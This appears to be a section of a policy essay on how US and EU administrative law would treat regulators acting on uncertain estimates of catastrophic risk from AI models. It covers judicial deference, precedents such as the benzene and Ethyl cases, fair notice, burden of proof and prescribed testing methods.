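Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency's decision that is unlawful or "arbitrary". An agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it ignores important evidence, fails to explain its reasoning or treats similar companies differently for no reason. Judges accept an agency's factual findings if a reasonable person could have reached them from the same evidence, even if the judges themselves disagree.

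Suppose one panel of experts finds that a model adds 0.08 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, and an equally qualified panel finds 0.22. An agency that relied on 0.22 and explained why would have a good chance of winning in court. An agency that relied on 0.08 and allowed the model would be even less likely to lose, because American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a rule. Courts therefore mostly review decisions that may be too strict, which gives an agency that fears losing a reason to be lenient.

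Judges defer much less to agencies on what a law means. For forty years they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now interpret statutes for themselves. They still defer to agencies' findings of fact. If Congress has clearly left a choice to an agency, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" requirements, judges check only that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Court again told judges to defer substantially to agencies on technical matters.

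Under the example rule, a judge would decide whether "human-caused" includes a laboratory accident, because that is a question of law. The judge would mostly defer to the agency on whether a third group of attackers will try to start an epidemic, because that is a prediction. The choice between the mean and an upper bound could be treated as a question of law or left to the agency. If the statute didn't mention it, a developer could argue that the law requires a best estimate. If Congress had told the agency to choose, the court would probably accept the agency's choice.

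### Significant risk without an exact probability

The closest American precedent on proving an uncertain risk is the benzene case of 1980, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures below 10 parts per million. Under its policy for all substances that cause cancer, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as companies could manage.

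The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find that existing exposures posed a significant risk. A fifth thought Congress had given the agency unconstitutionally vague instructions.

Part of the lead opinion would help an AI regulator because it held that an agency has "no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm". Under that opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is clearly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. An agency may also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them, but it has to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. Only three justices joined this part of the opinion, so it carries less authority than the result.

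OSHA refused to use an industry witness's estimate that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. At that rate, up to 15 of them would die over a 45-year career, or 1 in 2,000, which isn't far from the Court's example of a significant risk. OSHA thought the estimate was too low and replied that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. In 1987 it issued the same limit again, with its own estimate of the deaths the limit would prevent. A regulator that banned an AI model after declaring the probability of catastrophe unmeasurable would be repeating OSHA's mistake. A rough estimate with a clear explanation would be easier to defend.

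A developer could still use the Court's examples against the regulator. At the example rule's limit, if the epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people and the risk were spread evenly over eight billion, each person's yearly chance of dying would be about 1 in 80 million. That is closer to the Court's example of one in a billion than to its example of one in a thousand.

### Acting before anyone can prove harm

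The government could reply by citing an earlier case about lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in stages. People also absorb lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source. EPA concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify precisely how much airborne lead was dangerous.

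The companies demanded proof that petrol alone caused actual harm. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, initially agreed, two to one. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted evidence that car emissions added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard.

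The full court then upheld the rule by five votes to four. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town it never hits, so an agency can act on a danger before any harm occurs. EPA could also consider lead from cars together with lead from other sources, which would help a regulator facing ten developers who each add a small risk. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* summarises the court's idea of danger as the risk multiplied by the size of the harm, within reasonable limits. On that view, a small probability of 100,000 deaths can count as a danger, even if each person's risk is tiny.

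*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* is weaker support for upholding a decision based on an estimate than it was in 1976. The majority gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of "endanger", which judges no longer owe an agency after *Loper Bright*. But the majority also relied on the word's ordinary meaning. Congress strengthened the statute in 1977 by letting EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, and Congress could use similar words in a law on AI.

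EPA also had better evidence than an AI regulator would have. Scientists could measure lead in air and blood, and doctors knew the effects of high doses. Even so, the agency took five years to get from its first announcement to its victory in court, much longer than most AI models stay at the frontier.

### Settling an uncertain number once

An agency can avoid arguing about the same uncertain figure in every case by setting one assumption for all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that certain long-lived wastes would never leak from an underground storage site after it was sealed, though it admitted that water might get in. Environmental campaigners wanted each board to be able to weigh that possibility before licensing a plant.

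In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the Supreme Court sided with the Commission 8–0. The Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". The Commission had also balanced the optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the store was sealed. The justices refused to judge one figure apart from the rest of the calculation.

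An AI regulator could similarly assume two attempted attacks a year and presume that a model makes each attempt ten times more likely to succeed. If a developer objected that the tenfold increase was too high, the regulator could answer that it had probably underestimated the number of attempts. But the nuclear case concerned a law that requires agencies to consider environmental harm, and nobody faced a fine.

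A standard assumption also has to fit the product. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit set aside EPA's use of a general model of how gases spread because the agency had applied it to a chemical that is solid at room temperature. A developer could raise a similar objection if a regulator used a formula written for chatbots to judge an AI model that operates laboratory equipment.

### Fair notice before a fine

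A court can accept an agency's reading of a rule and still cancel a fine if the company could not have known that the agency read the rule that way. In 1995 the D.C. Circuit cancelled General Electric's $25,000 fine for this reason, although it accepted EPA's reading of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals.

The example rule's limit of 0.1 gives a developer little notice unless the developer also knows how the regulator will calculate the probability. Suppose a company honestly estimates 0.08 and releases its model, and the regulator then estimates 0.22 because of secret intelligence about a third group. The company would have a strong case against a fine, but probably a weaker one against an order to withdraw the model from then on.

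*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), a self-published policy paper, proposes that regulators replace phrases such as "significant uplift" with lists of things a model can do. For example, the third risk level includes a model that lets a research team produce leading AI capabilities more than twice as fast as teams without it. Such lists would give developers much better notice of what the rules cover. However, the scheme also covers any unlisted task of "equal complexity or safety consequence", which brings back some of the vagueness Ayobami objects to.

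Giving developers fair notice of what a test covers can conflict with keeping the test secure. Ayobami's precedent is the stress test for American banks, in which the Federal Reserve tests every bank against the same hypothetical recession. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, partly because it kept the models it used secret, and in 2025 the Fed proposed publishing them. A regulator that keeps its virology questions secret, so that developers can't train on them, should expect a similar lawsuit. It could publish the skills it tests, the marking scheme and some old questions, and keep only the current questions secret.

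### Precaution and penalties in Europe

EU law lets authorities act on uncertain risks, within limits set out in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its own scientific committee had advised that the evidence didn't show an immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, ruling that authorities don't have to wait until a risk is fully apparent but can't act on a "purely hypothetical" one that rests on conjecture. They must decide what level of risk is unacceptable and assess the risk as thoroughly as they can. They may reject their advisers' opinion if they give reasons of a similar scientific standard.

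A ban on a model that does well on virology tests would probably meet this standard if the EU had laboratory studies and a serious expert assessment to support it, but a ban based only on one person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe probably wouldn't.

An estimate that justifies withdrawing a model to prevent future harm might not justify fining its provider for past conduct. In competition cases, the European Commission has to prove the infringement and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. Judges may well treat fines under the AI Act the same way.

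Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or through negligence, did one of the following:

- broke its duties under the Act;
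- gave incomplete or misleading information;
- refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate;
- failed to carry out measures that the Commission had requested.

The European Commission does not have to prove a probability before it acts against an AI provider. It can request safeguards when its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider that refuses. The provider has a right to see the preliminary findings and respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

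### If the agency must prove a breach

The example rule could make it an offence to exceed the limit, and the agency would have to prove that a model had done so. With the 6.7-fold uncertainty used earlier, a model with a median estimate of 0.05 points has a 27 per cent chance of being over the limit, so the agency would lose. A model with a median estimate of 0.2 points has a 73 per cent chance, so the agency would win if the court believed the estimate.

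Whether a court would uphold the decision depends partly on who makes it first. Judges defer to an agency's finding, but if the government has to sue for the fine, it gets no such deference and the developer can probably demand a jury. Federal judges also exclude expert evidence if they think the method is unreliable. They consider whether anyone has tested it, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. Laboratory trials and jailbreak tests should do well by these standards, but a panel's estimate of how many groups will attempt an attack would do badly because nobody knows its error rate.

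The best evidence may also be secret. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the secretary of commerce, at a hearing on an emergency order, to show the developer all the information behind the order. An intelligence service might rather leave a model on sale than reveal how it knows about a group of attackers.

The bill partly avoids these difficulties by separating the finding of danger from the penalty. The secretary orders a suspension, and a court can review the final order under the deferential standard. A developer that disobeys can't contest the order's validity when the government sues for the fine. Until the final order is issued, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence.

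Requiring proof of a breach leaves many models on the market that may exceed the limit. If the estimates are well calibrated, nearly half of the models with a median estimate just under 0.1 points would exceed it.

### If the developer must prove compliance

Moving the burden of proof to the developer matters on its own only when the evidence is evenly balanced or almost absent. Otherwise, if the developer only has to show that compliance is more likely than not, the model at 0.05 points still passes and the model at 0.2 still fails. To stop the model at 0.05, the law must also require the developer to show compliance with more confidence, such as 95 per cent.

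Only Congress could shift the burden of proof to industry. OSHA lost the benzene case partly because it had done so without authority from Congress, although the lead opinion acknowledged that Congress had sometimes shifted the burden for toxic substances. Congress has also required makers of new tobacco products to show that selling them is appropriate for the protection of public health. The Food and Drug Administration has refused many flavoured e-cigarettes for lack of evidence. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of the manufacturers' complaint that the agency had unfairly changed its demands, and sent one point back to a lower court.

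A regulator's refusal to approve a model is easier to defend in court than a fine for failing to prove the model safe. A law could therefore require approval before release and punish only developers that release a model without it, which is simple to prove. A refusal to let a developer publish a model's weights might be harder to defend. American appeals judges have treated computer source code as speech, and if they extended this to weights, the government would have to justify the restriction whatever the statute said about the burden of proof.

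This design does little about mistaken approvals. A developer with persuasive experts may win approval for a dangerous model, and members of the public would struggle to challenge the decision because American courts require people who sue to show that a decision harms them personally.

### If the offence is departing from a method

A rule is easiest to defend in court if it makes it an offence to release a model without following a prescribed method. The method in the previous section required a model's safeguards to withstand 53 serious attacks by testers. If a developer released a model after only 40, the agency could prove its case from the test records alone, without expert testimony on the probability of an epidemic. The developer would also have had fair notice of the requirement.

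The developer could still challenge the method itself, including the two attempts a year and the tenfold default. Courts' deference to technical predictions would help the regulator if reputable scientists supported the assumptions. Congress could help more by authorising the default in the statute, as it did with the extra factor of 10 that protects children from pesticides.

Legal writers disagree about how much of the method the law should specify. Ayobami wants policymakers to define the risk levels and the action required at each one in advance. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, prefers to give a federal agency broad power to write detailed rules. He thinks Illinois's law on AI audits, which relies on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards", will lead auditors to compete for customers by being lenient.

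Yet Bullock also warns against relying on broad powers to fill gaps. He was writing about earlier draft legislation from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, which had the same gap in its penalties as the current bill. Courts have become sceptical of agencies that stretch their powers, so he wants Congress to state the penalty explicitly. He objects on similar grounds to the government's use of export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. He argues that the legal basis was doubtful and that Anthropic got no due process.

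A prescribed method controls only the risks it covers. If its assumptions about attackers were wrong, a developer whose model passed all 53 attacks could still argue that it had complied with the law. Weak methods also encourage token compliance. Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which satisfied California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms.

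Putting the method in guidance lets the regulator revise it every few months, but guidance doesn't bind anyone, so an American agency can't fine a developer merely for ignoring it. To make the method binding, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones, which often takes more than a year. A statute could solve this by letting developers either follow the current guidance or prove in some other way that they comply with the 0.1 limit. The regulator would then have to prove only that the developer had done neither. A developer halfway through its 53 attacks could reasonably object if the guidance changed, so the statute should let it finish under the old version unless the regulator had found a serious flaw.
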